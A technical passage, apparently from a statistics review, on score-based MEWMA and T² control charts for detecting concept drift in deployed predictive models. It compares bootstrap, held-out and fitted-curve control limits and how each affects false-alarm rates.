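The formula for T² requires the inverse of Σ, which can fail to exist in a large model. If there are fewer training cases than parameters, the sample covariance matrix is always singular, meaning that in some direction the training scores do not vary at all. Even with more cases, the variance in some directions may be so small that the inverse is unreliable. Splitting T² into perpendicular directions shows why this matters. If $q_j$ is the j-th eigenvector of Σ and $\nu_j$ the variance of the scores along it, then

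$$T_t^2 = \sum_j \frac{\left[q_j^{T}(z_t - \bar{s})\right]^2}{\nu_j}$$

A tiny $\nu_j$ turns a trivial movement along $q_j$ into a huge contribution to T².

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by adding a small constant to every diagonal entry of Σ, which adds the same constant to every $\nu_j$. One way to choose the constant is to cap the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. Suppose the cap is 10⁴, the largest variance is 10 and the smallest is 0.00001, a ratio of one million. Adding 0.00099 brings the ratio down to the cap. The largest variance hardly changes, but the smallest becomes about 100 times larger, so a movement in that direction adds about a hundredth as much to T² as before.

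An alternative is a pseudo-inverse, which drops every direction whose variance is below a set fraction of the largest variance and inverts the rest. This amounts to a principal component analysis of the scores. The chart then cannot detect a shift that lies entirely in the dropped directions. Zhang and colleagues prefer the added constant because it keeps some sensitivity in every direction.

The added constant makes T² depend on the units of the inputs, whereas T² computed with an exact inverse does not. For example, if a lender records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the variance of the score for the income coefficient becomes a million times larger while the constant stays the same. Putting all inputs on a common scale before fitting the model reduces this problem.

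Large models usually also have a penalty on their parameters, which needs only a small adjustment. If the training objective subtracts a penalty J(θ) from the total log-likelihood, Zhang and colleagues define a regularised score:

$$s^{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta; x, y) = s(\theta; x, y) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

For the common penalty $J(\theta) = \frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, the last term is cθ/n. The regularised scores, which include this term, average zero over the training cases. The term cancels when Zhang and colleagues subtract the reference mean, but Wu and Apley take that mean to be zero, so they must use regularised scores.

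### Scoring only the last layer

Monitoring only some of a neural network's parameters is often simpler. The network that Wu and Apley fitted to their simulated oscillator has 80 inputs, four hidden layers of 32 units, and about 5,800 parameters. With only 3,000 training cases, the covariance matrix of the full score vector would have been singular. Following a suggestion by Zhang and colleagues, they monitored only the final layer, which has 32 weights and an intercept.

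This layer is a linear regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer. If h(x) stands for those 32 outputs, the prediction is $\hat{y} = w^{T}h(x) + b$, and the score is

$$s = \frac{y - \hat{y}}{\sigma^2}\,\bigl(h(x),\ 1\bigr)$$

apart from the penalty term. The covariance matrix now has 561 distinct entries instead of about 17 million. Training still estimates all the parameters, but monitoring treats the hidden layers as a fixed way of turning inputs into features.

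Using only the last layer's scores makes some drift undetectable. Their mean stays at zero if the new errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. Suppose an input had no influence on the outcome during training, so the hidden layers learned to ignore it. If this input later begins to affect the outcome, and it has mean zero and is independent of the other inputs, the errors it causes are unrelated to the features. The last layer's mean score then stays at zero, whereas the mean scores of the first-layer weights would generally change.

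### Other losses and an added layer

Some networks have no final linear layer, and many are trained with a loss that is not a log-likelihood. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) handles both cases. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system that takes in the system's sensor data and helps to control it. The paper's network predicts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the system's future states.

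After training, they append a linear layer whose weight matrix is the identity and whose intercepts are zero. It passes every prediction through unchanged, but its weights have gradients. If the original network has outputs $o_1, \dots, o_r$, the gradient for the weight that links output k to final prediction j is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}_j}\; o_k$$

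where ℓ is the loss. These gradients depend on the network's features only through its predictions, so they can reveal fewer kinds of drift than the scores of an ordinary last layer with many features.

The loss can be any differentiable measure of error. For the 95th percentile, Chen and colleagues use a loss whose slope with respect to the prediction is −0.95 if the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 if it is below. If the prediction is accurate, 5% of outcomes are above it and the slope averages zero. If 15% are above it, the average is −0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = −0.10. One outcome is enough to compute a slope for each predicted percentile, even though the true percentiles are never observed.

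If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, its gradient is the score with the sign reversed, and T² is the same. For other losses, the mean gradient may not be zero even in stable data, because training may stop short of the best fit or the monitored loss may differ from the training loss. Chen and colleagues train the network to predict several time steps ahead but monitor only its predictions for the next step, because otherwise they would have to wait for the later outcomes. Since the mean gradient may not be zero, they estimate both $\bar{s}$ and Σ from stable data that the model was not trained on, and use a further batch to set the control limit. They leave out weights that affect only later time steps, because the gradient for those weights is always zero.

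Protection against covariate shift depends on the mean score being zero at every value of the inputs, so a nonzero reference mean weakens it. If the mean score is nonzero and varies with the inputs, the overall mean can change when only the mix of inputs changes.

### What does it cost to ignore correlations?

An added layer with r outputs has r² weights, so its covariance matrix has r⁴ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of r⁶ operations. With ten outputs, that is about a million operations on a matrix of 10,000 entries. Chen and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which reduces T² to a sum over the individual gradients:

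$$T_t^2 = \sum_j \frac{(z_{t,j} - \bar{s}_j)^2}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

Using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix requires just one division per weight, or 100 in the example, but it treats the components as uncorrelated. Suppose two score components have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and their means move in opposite directions, to (0.5, −0.5). The squared distance of the new mean is 2.5 with the full matrix and 0.5 with the diagonal alone. The diagonal version also needs a control limit about 43% higher, because two components that usually rise and fall together produce larger values of its statistic by chance. Relative to the control limit, its signal is about a seventh as strong as the full version's. If the means instead move to (0.5, 0.5), the diagonal version's signal is about a quarter stronger than the full version's.

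In the running example, using only the diagonal loses no information because the two scores are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated because x is centred at zero. If x ran from 0 to 2√3 instead, the scores for the intercept and slope would have a correlation of 0.87. This change of origin would not affect T² with the full matrix, but it would change the diagonal version.

Chen and colleagues compared the full matrix, its diagonal and K-FAC, a method that approximates a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. They used a simulated regression with skewed noise whose size varied with the input. The diagonal had the shortest detection delay and the lowest false-alarm rate, both when the mean drifted and when only the variance did. K-FAC did no better than the full matrix. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the diagonal introduces a small bias but varies less from sample to sample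 because it has far fewer entries to estimate. This is plausible when stable data are scarce, but one simulated benchmark is not enough to show that the diagonal would also do better with plentiful data and strongly correlated scores.

### Why tree models do not fit directly

A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, such as whether income is above $40,000, until the case reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Moving this threshold by one dollar leaves almost every prediction the same and makes the few others change abruptly. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the threshold is therefore zero or undefined, and a chart cannot use it. Random forests and boosted trees have the same problem because they combine hundreds of such trees.

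The leaf values are easier to handle. If the thresholds stay fixed, a regression tree is a linear model with one parameter per leaf. The score for a leaf is the residual if the case lands there and zero otherwise, and these scores average zero over the training cases. A chart of these scores could detect a change in the average outcome within a leaf. In a boosted model, however, each tree's leaf scores add up to the same residual, so Σ is singular no matter how many cases there are.

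### Cases that arrive in batches

A lender may learn the outcomes of 500 loans at once at the end of a month. Wu and Apley recommend shuffling such a batch into random order and adding the cases to the MEWMA one at a time. The control limit depends only on how many cases have arrived since monitoring began, so shuffling does not affect it. Keeping the file's original order is riskier because neighbouring scores may be similar, for example if the records are sorted by branch, and the MEWMA would then vary more than the covariance formula predicts.

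The shuffle affects T². With λ = 0.01, the last 100 of the 500 cases receive 63% of the weight and the first 100 about 1%. Two random orders of the same batch can therefore give values on opposite sides of the limit. An operator should fix the order before computing T², since trying several orders and picking one would distort the false-alarm rate.

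## How is the control limit set?

The control limit determines how often the chart raises a false alarm. The usual target is a pointwise false-alarm rate α, the probability that T² exceeds the limit at a given time when nothing has changed. With α = 0.001, the limit is the value that T² exceeds one time in a thousand in stable data. This value is hard to find because few stable values of T² are that high. An analyst can calculate the limit from a formula, read it off held-out data, extrapolate it from a fitted curve or simulate it with a bootstrap.

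### The textbook limit

The chi-squared approximation from the previous section gives a limit directly. For d monitored parameters and n training cases, it settles at

$$CL = \left(\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda} + \frac{1}{n}\right)\chi^2_{d,\,1-\alpha}$$

where the last factor is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. In the running example, a straight line fitted to 2,000 cases with λ = 0.01, this gives 0.0055 × 13.8 = 0.076. The formula follows from the covariance that Wu and Apley derive for the MEWMA, although they don't use it as a limit themselves. Without the term 1/n for estimation error, the limit would be 0.069 and the false-alarm rate would nearly double, to 0.0019.

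The formula depends on three assumptions. The smoothed vector must be close to normal, which requires a small λ and outcomes that are not too rare. Successive scores must be independent. The covariance matrix Σ, estimated from the training cases, must also describe the scores of new cases.

Flexible models often break the last condition by overfitting. If this makes T² 20% too large on new cases, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.003 with two parameters and to about 0.014 with 33. The increase is larger with 33 parameters because a chi-squared variable with many degrees of freedom stays proportionally closer to its mean. Its 0.999 quantile, which sets the limit, is 6.9 times the mean for two degrees of freedom but only 1.9 times the mean for 33, so a 20% error covers a larger share of the distance from the mean to the limit.

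### A limit from held-out data

Zhang and colleagues avoid these assumptions. They run the chart over the Phase I data, which they held out when fitting the model, and set the limit at the 1 − α sample quantile of the T² values. This works for any distribution of T². Overfitting does little harm, because a Σ that is too small inflates T² for held-out and new cases alike. The held-out cases also stay in their original order, so if neighbouring scores tend to be similar, the limit rises to allow for it.

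The drawback is that the method needs a great deal of data. Among 1,000 held-out values, the 0.999 quantile is roughly the largest or second largest. These values are also far from independent, because each MEWMA keeps 99% of the previous one when λ = 0.01. If the MEWMA is normally distributed, the correlation between two T² values h cases apart is $(1-\lambda)^{2h}$. The average of 1,000 such values is then only as precise as the average of

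$$\frac{1000}{1 + 2\sum_{h\ge 1} 0.99^{2h}} = \frac{1000}{99.5} \approx 10$$

independent ones. The largest of ten independent values typically falls near the 93rd percentile, far below the 99.9th.

However, ten independent values is too low a count for setting a control limit. High peaks of T² pass more quickly than the slow swings that dominate its average, so a long series contains more than ten separate peaks. By a rough estimate, 1,000 values have as many chances of a high peak as 70 to 100 independent ones. The largest of 70 independent values is typically near the 99th percentile, so a limit meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would give about 0.01.

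False alarms bunch together, which shows the same problem. Once T² rises above the correct limit, it typically stays there for around ten cases. A set of 1,000 held-out values contains one value above the correct limit on average, but about nine sets in ten contain none, so even their largest value is below the limit. The remaining sets each contain a whole run of values above it.

The reference mean lowers the limit further. Zhang and colleagues measure T² from the mean score of the held-out cases. This mean partly follows the chance variation in those cases, which reduces their variance factor from 0.0050 to about 0.0040. For new cases, the error in the mean adds to the variation, raising the factor to 0.0060. With 1,000 held-out cases, the typical limit is about 9.2 × 0.0040 = 0.037, where 9.2 is the typical largest of 70 chi-squared values. The correct limit would be 0.0060 × 13.8 = 0.083.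 New cases would exceed 0.037 about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as intended.

Wu and Apley estimate that the method needs at least 10,000 held-out cases for α = 0.001. Even a sample of that size would contain only about one run of values above the correct limit, so the estimated limit would still vary noticeably between samples. They also note that the method was meant for much larger samples or a less strict α, and is much more accurate at α = 0.01.

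A chart with a longer memory also needs a larger sample. In a credit-card example, Zhang and colleagues set λ = 0.001, which gives a memory of 1,000 customers, or roughly a week of data. Their held-out data cover a year but are equivalent to only about fifty independent values for estimating the average of T².

### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

Chen and colleagues use a digital twin that updates its model after each detected change. The old control limit does not apply to the new model, so they need to reset it while the system is running. They estimate that a sample quantile for α = 0.0001 requires about 10,000 values, which would take too long to collect. Instead, they fit a curve to a smaller set of T² values and extrapolate to the quantile they need.

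The curve is a scaled noncentral chi-squared distribution. An ordinary chi-squared variable is a sum of squared normal variables with mean zero, and the noncentral version lets these means differ from zero. The noncentral version suits T² because estimation error gives the scores of new cases a constant offset. Chen and colleagues fit the curve by matching its moments, such as the mean and variance, to those of the observed T² values. They repeat the fit on bootstrap samples of these values and take the median of the resulting limits to reduce the influence of a few outliers.

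In their first example, a simulated system with two state variables, they estimate the mean and variances of the gradients from 200 stable steps. They then fit the curve to T² values from another 500 steps, with λ = 0.05. By the formula above, these 500 values are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. In their second example, a simulated metal-printing process, they set λ = 0.02 and α = 0.0001. They compute the initial limit from 3,000 T² values, but each reset uses only 500, equivalent to about ten independent ones. Resampling cannot add peaks that the data don't contain, so the limit depends heavily on whether the curve has the right shape far beyond the observed values.

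Chen and colleagues had mixed results after a reset. They ran the first example 30 times with each of several update methods, and the system changed twice in each run. When they updated the network with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices, no run had a false alarm between the first reset and the second change, and three had one after the second reset. When they updated only the last layer, 23 of the 30 runs had a false alarm after the second reset. They suggest that the last layer was too inflexible to fit the changed system, which left errors that the recalibration did not capture. They regard the limit as a practical compromise that does not strictly guarantee the intended false-alarm rate.

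### The nested bootstrap

A bootstrap draws new samples from an existing one, with replacement, to simulate the variation between samples from the real population. Wu and Apley use it at two levels. The outer level simulates the choice of training data, and the inner level simulates the stream of new cases. This lets them fit the final model to all the stable data instead of splitting it in half, which would double the variance of the fitted parameters.

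Before the bootstrap begins, they fit the model to all n cases, choose tuning parameters such as the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, and compute Σ from the scores. The limit then takes five steps, shown here with the numbers from the running example:

1. **Resample the training data.** Draw 2,000 cases with replacement from the original 2,000. Some cases appear several times, and others not at all. The chance that a given case is left out is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 0.368, so the sample contains about 1,264 different cases and leaves out 736.
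2. **Refit the model** to the resampled cases with the same tuning parameters, and compute a new covariance matrix from their scores.
3. **Score the cases left out.** The refitted model has never seen these 736 "out-of-bag" cases, so they can stand in for future data.
4. **Simulate new streams.** Draw scores with replacement from these 736, run the MEWMA on them from a starting value of zero, apply the correction described below and compute T² after each case. Repeat this 200 times.
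5. **Pool the results.** Repeat steps 1 to 4 with 100 outer samples. For each time i since monitoring began, this gives 100 × 200 = 20,000 values of T². The limit for time i is their 0.999 quantile, which about 20 of them exceed.

The out-of-bag scores solve the overfitting problem. If a model fits its training cases too closely, the refitted models do too, and their out-of-bag scores are too large relative to their covariance matrices. This inflates the simulated T² values much as it will inflate the real ones, so the limit rises to match. If Σ needs a small constant added to its diagonal before it can be inverted, Wu and Apley add the same constant in every refit. The refits often need it more because they contain fewer distinct cases.

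The 200 streams from one outer sample share a model and a pool of scores, so the 20,000 values are not independent, and adding inner streams cannot replace adding refits. Wu and Apley recommend at least 200 inner streams, which take little computation, and as many refits as computing time allows.

### Why the simulated scores vary too much

The simulated streams come from a pool of only 736 scores, while real cases come from a practically unlimited population. The pool's average differs by chance from the population mean, which shifts every simulated stream by the same amount. This shift is typically 0.037 standard deviations of a single score. The ordinary variation of the MEWMA is 0.071 in the same units, so the shift is too large to ignore.

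Two abbreviations make the calculation easier to follow:

$$a_i = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2i}\right], \qquad b_i = \left[1-(1-\lambda)^i\right]^2$$

The first factor belongs to the variation of new cases and the second to a constant offset in their mean score. In this notation, the previous section's covariance for a real stream is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i) \approx \left(a_i + \frac{b_i}{n}\right)\Sigma$$

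A simulated stream has both parts as well as a third, from the average of the out-of-bag pool. The pool contains 0.368n cases, so its average has covariance Σ/(0.368n):

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^{\text{boot}}) \approx \left(a_i + \frac{b_i}{n} + \frac{b_i}{0.368\,n}\right)\Sigma = \left(a_i + \frac{3.72\,b_i}{n}\right)\Sigma$$

The constant is 3.72 = 1 + 1/0.368. The ratio of the two covariances is the correction factor:

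$$k(\lambda, i, n) = \frac{a_i + 3.72\,b_i/n}{a_i + b_i/n}$$

Wu and Apley divide each simulated MEWMA vector by √k before computing its T², which brings its covariance back to that of a real stream. They leave the MEWMA of the real cases unchanged. In the running example, a settles at 0.00503 and b at 1, so

$$k = \frac{0.00503 + 0.00186}{0.00503 + 0.00050} \approx 1.25$$

Without the correction, the limit would be about 0.095 instead of 0.076, and the false-alarm rate would be 0.0002 instead of 0.001. The chart would then take longer to detect real drift. The correction factor matters more when the training sample is small or the memory is long. For example, with λ = 0.001 and the same 2,000 cases, the factor would be 2.4.

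Theorem 3.1 proves that the vectors simulated by a standard nested bootstrap vary too much, and Remark 3.1 reports that the uncorrected limit is typically far too large. The paper's abstract incorrectly states the opposite, that this bootstrap "substantially underestimates the variability of the monitoring statistic", but the derivation supports the theorem. The abstract's wording would fit a simpler bootstrap without the outer loop, which sets the limit too low because it ignores the model's estimation error.

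The derivation assumes, as an approximation, that a refitted model's parameters vary around the true values only as much as the original model's do. But a refit's parameters contain the original sample's error plus a resampling error of about the same size, so their variance is about twice as large. Counting both errors changes the constant from 3.72 to 4.72 and the factor k in the running example from 1.25 to 1.34. By this calculation, Wu and Apley's limit is about 7% too high, a small error on the cautious side, and its false-alarm rate is about 0.0006.

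### A limit that rises over time

The MEWMA starts at zero, so T² is small at first, and a limit with a constant false-alarm rate has to start low and rise. The table shows the chi-squared limit for the running example at several times and the correction factor for the bootstrap. The earliest limit is the least reliable, because an average of ten scores may not be close to normal.

| New cases so far | Variance factor | Chi-squared limit | Correction factor k |
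|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.0033 | 0.045 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.0046 | 0.063 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.0053 | 0.073 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.0055 | 0.076 | 1.24 |

If an operator used the final limit of 0.076 from the start, the false-alarm rate after 50 cases would be about one in 100,000. The chart would be needlessly slow to detect drift that begins soon after the model is deployed. Wu and Apley prove that their bootstrap limit also settles at a constant, so an operator can stop computing new values once it has levelled off.

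### False alarms in the running example

Wu and Apley compared their limit with the held-out one by repeating the running example 50 times without drift. Each time, they generated 2,000 new training cases, fitted the line, set the limits and monitored 1,000 further cases. For the held-out limit, they fitted the line to the first half of the training data and took the 0.999 quantile of T² from the second half.

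With the bootstrap limit, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the target of 0.001 throughout, but with the held-out limit it rose above 0.06. That is fairly close to the earlier rough estimate of 0.05, which accounted only for the small number of independent peaks and the error in the reference mean.

Wu and Apley attribute the excess false alarms to a held-out limit that is constant over time and based on too little data. The constant limit can explain little of the excess, because T² starts small and a constant limit therefore tends to cause too few false alarms early on. The shortage of data must be the main reason.

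Fifty repetitions are enough to show that 0.06 is far from the target, but too few to measure a rate of 0.001 precisely. At that rate, 50 charts would produce an average of 0.05 false alarms at any given time. Pooling all 1,000 times raises the expected count to 50, but those false alarms would come in a few runs and so provide less information than 50 independent ones.

### The oscillator experiment

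The second experiment is larger and harder. Wu and Apley simulated two masses that move along a line, attached to springs and linked by a nonlinear force. Each case is a separate simulation with random starting positions and velocities. Its inputs are the positions and velocities of both masses at 20 evenly spaced times between 0 and 30, 80 numbers in all. The outcome is the system's energy at time 12 plus random noise. Since time 12 falls between two of the recorded times, the network must estimate the energy from the states before and after it.

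Wu and Apley used the network described earlier, with 3,000 training cases and 33 monitored parameters in its last layer. They set λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, and used 50 refits with 200 simulated streams each. The correction factor settles at 1.17 in this setting. After 200 new cases, they increased one mass by 10%, the other by 20% and the stiffness of one spring by 30%. They tried noise standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.20, and ran 8,000 repetitions with new training and monitoring data each time.

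Before the change, the bootstrap limit kept the false-alarm rate close to or below 0.001 at both noise levels. This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment provides. With 8,000 repetitions, a rate of 0.001 means about eight false alarms at any given time, typically varying by about three by chance. The occasional rates below 0.001 are also consistent with a limit that is slightly too high. Besides the approximation in k, the refitted networks may raise the limit, since each sees only about 1,900 different cases and so probably overfits more than the original network.

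The held-out limit did much worse. At the low noise level, its false-alarm rate was almost one in ten, nearly 100 times the target. This is worse than in the first experiment, despite more training data. The 33 parameters probably explain part of the difference, because the same relative error in the limit changes the false-alarm rate more when T² has many degrees of freedom. The chart with the held-out limit also detected the change sooner, but Wu and Apley rightly dismiss that comparison, because any chart detects changes sooner if its limit is low enough to cause frequent false alarms.

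Detection with the bootstrap limit took longer at the higher noise level. However, concept drift may not explain every alarm after the change. Heavier masses and a stiffer spring also change how the system moves, and therefore the distribution of the 80 inputs. If the model is imperfect, that shift alone can move the mean score. The false-alarm results are unaffected because they come from before the change.

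### What the bootstrap assumes and costs

The proof behind k assumes that the model has the right form, identifiable parameters and a smooth log-likelihood, and that the training sample is large enough for the fitted parameters to be approximately normal. The oscillator network violates at least the first two conditions, yet its false-alarm rate stayed near the target. One likely reason is that the offset in the mean score has a covariance of about Σ/n even if a smooth model has the wrong form. The offset is approximately the negative of the training cases' average score at the pseudo-true parameter, and the covariance of that average does not depend on whether the model is right.

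The bootstrap's assumption of independence matters more. It treats all cases, past and future, as independent draws from one distribution, and both levels of resampling destroy their order. If neighbouring cases have similar scores, the real MEWMA varies more than the simulated one, and the limit is too low. This might happen to a lender if a local factory closure affects many loans from the same week. The held-out method keeps the original order and can allow for such patterns if the held-out period is long enough to contain many of them. In the metal-printing example, Chen and colleagues found regular peaks in T² whenever the printer began a new layer, and made sure their calibration data included them. Neither experiment by Wu and Apley tests this weakness, because all their cases were independent.

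The main cost of the bootstrap is refitting the model. For the oscillator, Wu and Apley measured these times on ordinary processors, without graphics chips:

| Method | Time to set the limit |
|---|---:|
| Nested bootstrap, one refit after another | 3.2 minutes |
| Nested bootstrap, refits divided among ten parallel tasks | 0.7 minutes |
| Nested bootstrap, all 50 refits in parallel | 0.1 minutes (estimate) |
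| Held-out limit, low noise | 0.5 minutes |
| Held-out limit, high noise | 0.7 minutes |

An operator needs to do the refits only once for each version of the model. The computing time is trivial for a network this small, but it grows in proportion to the training time. If one fit takes a day, 50 refits take 50 days of computing, though parallel machines can finish them sooner. A model that takes this long to train usually has a very large training set, so the operator may be able to hold out a long period of data instead.

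## What does a false-alarm rate of 0.001 promise?

The limits in the previous section aim for a pointwise false-alarm rate of 0.001, meaning that if nothing has changed, T² has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being above the limit at any given time. An operator may care more about how long the chart will run before its first false alarm, or how likely a false alarm is this year. If successive T² values were independent, both could be calculated from the pointwise rate. But they are strongly correlated, so the true values can differ from those calculations by a factor of ten.

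### Four ways to measure false alarms

The table compares 1,000 independent values with 1,000 cases of the running example, which has two parameters and λ = 0.01. In both, the pointwise false-alarm rate is 0.001 and no drift occurs. The figures for T² are rough estimates.

| Measure | Independent values | T² chart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pointwise rate: chance of exceeding the limit at a given time | 0.001 | 0.001 |
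| Conditional rate: the same chance if there has been no earlier alarm | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Average run length (ARL) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of any false alarm in 1,000 cases | 63% | 10% |

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives the two standard formulas for independent values. The ARL is 1/α, and the chance of at least one false alarm in T observations is $1-(1-\alpha)^T$. With α = 0.001 and T = 1,000, this chance is $1-0.999^{1000} = 0.63$. The conditional rate equals the pointwise rate because earlier values carry no information about the next one.

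In both columns, the expected number of values above the limit is one, because correlation between values doesn't change the expected count. But T² values above the limit come in clusters of about ten, so only about one run in ten has any. A new cluster begins about once in 10,000 cases, so the ARL is close to 10,000 rather than 1/α.

The effect is weaker when the memory is short. The EWMA chart in the first section, with λ = 0.25 and limits at three standard deviations, has a pointwise rate of 0.0027. The reciprocal is 370, but the chart's ARL is 500.

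A pointwise rate of 0.001 is therefore a stricter standard than it sounds, and it makes the chart slower to detect drift. For an ARL of 1,000, the limit in the running example could fall from 0.076 to roughly 0.045, which would raise the pointwise rate to almost 2%. Without noise, T² would reach the lower limit about 20 cases sooner after the drift. Two charts' detection delays are comparable only if both charts meet the same false-alarm standard.

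Wu and Apley acknowledge that designers often choose a limit by its ARL. They control the pointwise rate instead because calculating ARLs by simulation would take too much computation with a nested bootstrap. It may take less than they suggest, at least for small models. An operator could reuse the same refits and run the 20,000 simulated streams until each crosses a trial limit. At an ARL of 1,000, that takes about 20 million MEWMA updates per trial limit, which is little computation with two parameters.

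Their correction factor is a harder problem because it gives the simulated MEWMA the right variance at each time but the wrong behavior over time. In the running example, about 91% of the real variance comes from the noise of new cases and the rest from a constant offset. In the simulated streams, only 73% comes from noise. The simulated T² therefore moves more slowly and crosses the limit in fewer, longer clusters. An ARL estimated from these streams would probably be too long, and a limit based on it would probably be too low.

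### Dynamic limits that fix the conditional rate

Margavio, Conerly and colleagues (1995), in *Alarm rates for quality control charts*, proposed choosing a desired pattern of false-alarm rates over time along with the ARL. Dynamic probability control limits put this into practice by keeping the conditional rate at a chosen value α. Run lengths then follow the same geometric distribution as for independent values, with an ARL of 1/α. The limits come from a simulation that repeats four steps at each time:

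1. Move a large number of simulated stable charts forward by one observation.
2. Set the limit at the 1 − α quantile of their statistics.
3. Remove the charts above the limit, because they have already signalled.
4. Replace them with random copies of the remaining charts, and go on to the next time.

A pointwise limit omits the third and fourth steps. It counts every simulated chart at every time, including those already in the middle of a cluster.

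Aytaçoğlu, Driscoll and Woodall (2023), in *Design of adaptive EWMA control charts using the conditional false alarm rate*, tested these limits on an EWMA that gives extra weight to observations far from the current average. They used 500,000 simulated values at each time to set the limits, and then ran 10,000 stable charts. One comparison used a smoothing parameter of 0.0137, close to the value in the running example:

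| | ARL | 10% of charts had signalled by | 50% of charts had signalled by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant limit | 504 | 81 | 357 |
| Dynamic limit | 498 | 53 | 347 |
| Geometric distribution | 500 | 52 | 346 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the chart with the constant limit has fewer early false alarms because, as with T², a constant limit is too high while the statistic is still close to its starting value.

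Aytaçoğlu, Driscoll and Woodall (2021), in *Controlling the conditional false alarm rate for the MEWMA control chart*, had already applied the method to the multivariate chart. They found that the conditional false-alarm rate varied over time with limits based on the average run length, but stayed close to its target with dynamic limits. They assumed a known covariance matrix, so their results don't account for the error from estimating a model.

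More recently, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) applied dynamic limits to deployed classifiers in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. Their chart checks whether predicted probabilities still match how often events occur. They aimed for a conditional false-alarm rate of 0.005, or an ARL of 200. In eight simulated settings with stable predictions, the ARL was between 205 and 234. They attribute the difference to yes-or-no outcomes being discrete.

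Very low false-alarm rates need very large simulations. In an image-classification example, Franck and colleagues chose a rate of 0.00001 and simulated 100,000 values at each time. Only about one of those values lies above each limit, so the limits are quite noisy.

An operator could apply the same selection to Wu and Apley's simulated streams, but the surviving streams would increasingly come from refits that happened to have a small offset. The conditional rate would then be constant for the average surviving chart, though not for each one.

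### One chart or the average of many?

The bootstrap limit controls the false-alarm rate averaged over possible training samples, but each operator has only one fitted model, with its own constant offset. Some operators will therefore get more false alarms than intended, and others fewer.

The chi-squared approximation shows how much these rates differ. Suppose 2,000 training cases, two parameters, an accurate covariance matrix and a limit that makes the average pointwise rate 0.001. Once the limit has settled, the rates of individual charts are distributed as follows:

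| Rate of an individual chart | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.0008 | 0.00005 |
| Exceeded by one chart in 20 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Exceeded by one chart in 100 | 0.0036 | 0.018 |

With λ = 0.01, false-alarm rates differ modestly between charts, and about two thirds of charts have a rate below 0.001. With λ = 0.001, the noise of new cases averages out so much that the constant offset makes up half of the variance. Most charts then have almost no false alarms, while a few have many. A chart with a long memory therefore needs a large training sample, even if the average rate is exactly right.

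Research on simpler charts has found the same problem. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reviews studies of charts with estimated means and standard deviations. Early advice was to use about 300 single observations, enough to make the chart perform well on average. Later work on charts for the variance found that individual users often need several thousand observations to get close to the intended performance.

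Gandy and Kvaløy illustrate the risk with a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations from the mean and restarts at zero whenever the sum becomes negative. They aimed for an ARL of 100 and estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 past observations. Only about half of the charts had an ARL of at least 100, and more than a fifth had an ARL below 50.

Adjusting the limit until the ARL averaged over training samples equals the target does not help. A few charts with very long runs pull this average up, so the adjustment can lower the limit and give the other charts even more false alarms. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior*, reaches the same conclusion for charts that monitor a variance and instead sets the limit by the probability of a false alarm within the planned number of points.

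Wu and Apley average the pointwise rate, which errs in the safer direction. The charts with the highest false-alarm rates raise the average, which leads to a higher limit. The typical chart then has fewer false alarms than the target, as the medians in the table show.

Gandy and Kvaløy propose a limit that gives a chosen share of users, such as 90%, at least the intended ARL. They first compute the limit that would be right if the past data described the stable process perfectly. They then resample the past data many times, treating the original data as the truth. For each resample, they compare the limit a user would choose from it with the limit that user would need to get the intended ARL. The distribution of the differences shows how much to raise the first limit so that 90% of users get at least that ARL.

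In simulations with 50 past observations, this method protected 90% of users when the bootstrap drew from a fitted normal distribution and 87% when it resampled the observations themselves. With 500 observations, both versions came within a percentage point of the target. The average detection delay increased only slightly. Resampling the observations also worked well for skewed data, where the normal version failed. Gandy and Kvaløy obtained similar results for charts based on linear and logistic regression. They expect the method to extend to multivariate charts, but did not test this.

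Does and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee much more useful than a good average. In the running example, it would require only a slightly higher limit. By the chi-squared approximation, raising the limit from 0.076 to 0.082 would keep the pointwise rate at or below 0.001 for nine charts in ten. Wu and Apley's limit may already be close to 0.082, since the approximation in their correction factor makes the limit about 7% too high. That is a coincidence of this example, though, and with λ = 0.001 the limit would have to rise much further.

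### Guaranteeing a run length without a parametric model

All these methods need a good description of stable data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, guarantee a minimum ARL under weaker assumptions. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence for a change, and it can be pictured as the total value of a series of bets. Before each new case, a gambler stakes one unit on a change having happened and leaves all earlier winnings in play:

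$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

The factor $L_n$ is the payout on case n. Its expected value, given everything seen before, must be at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. The gambler then gains nothing on average, so the expected value of M when the chart stops is at most the expected number of units staked. If N is the time of the first alarm and the chart signals as soon as M reaches 1/α, then

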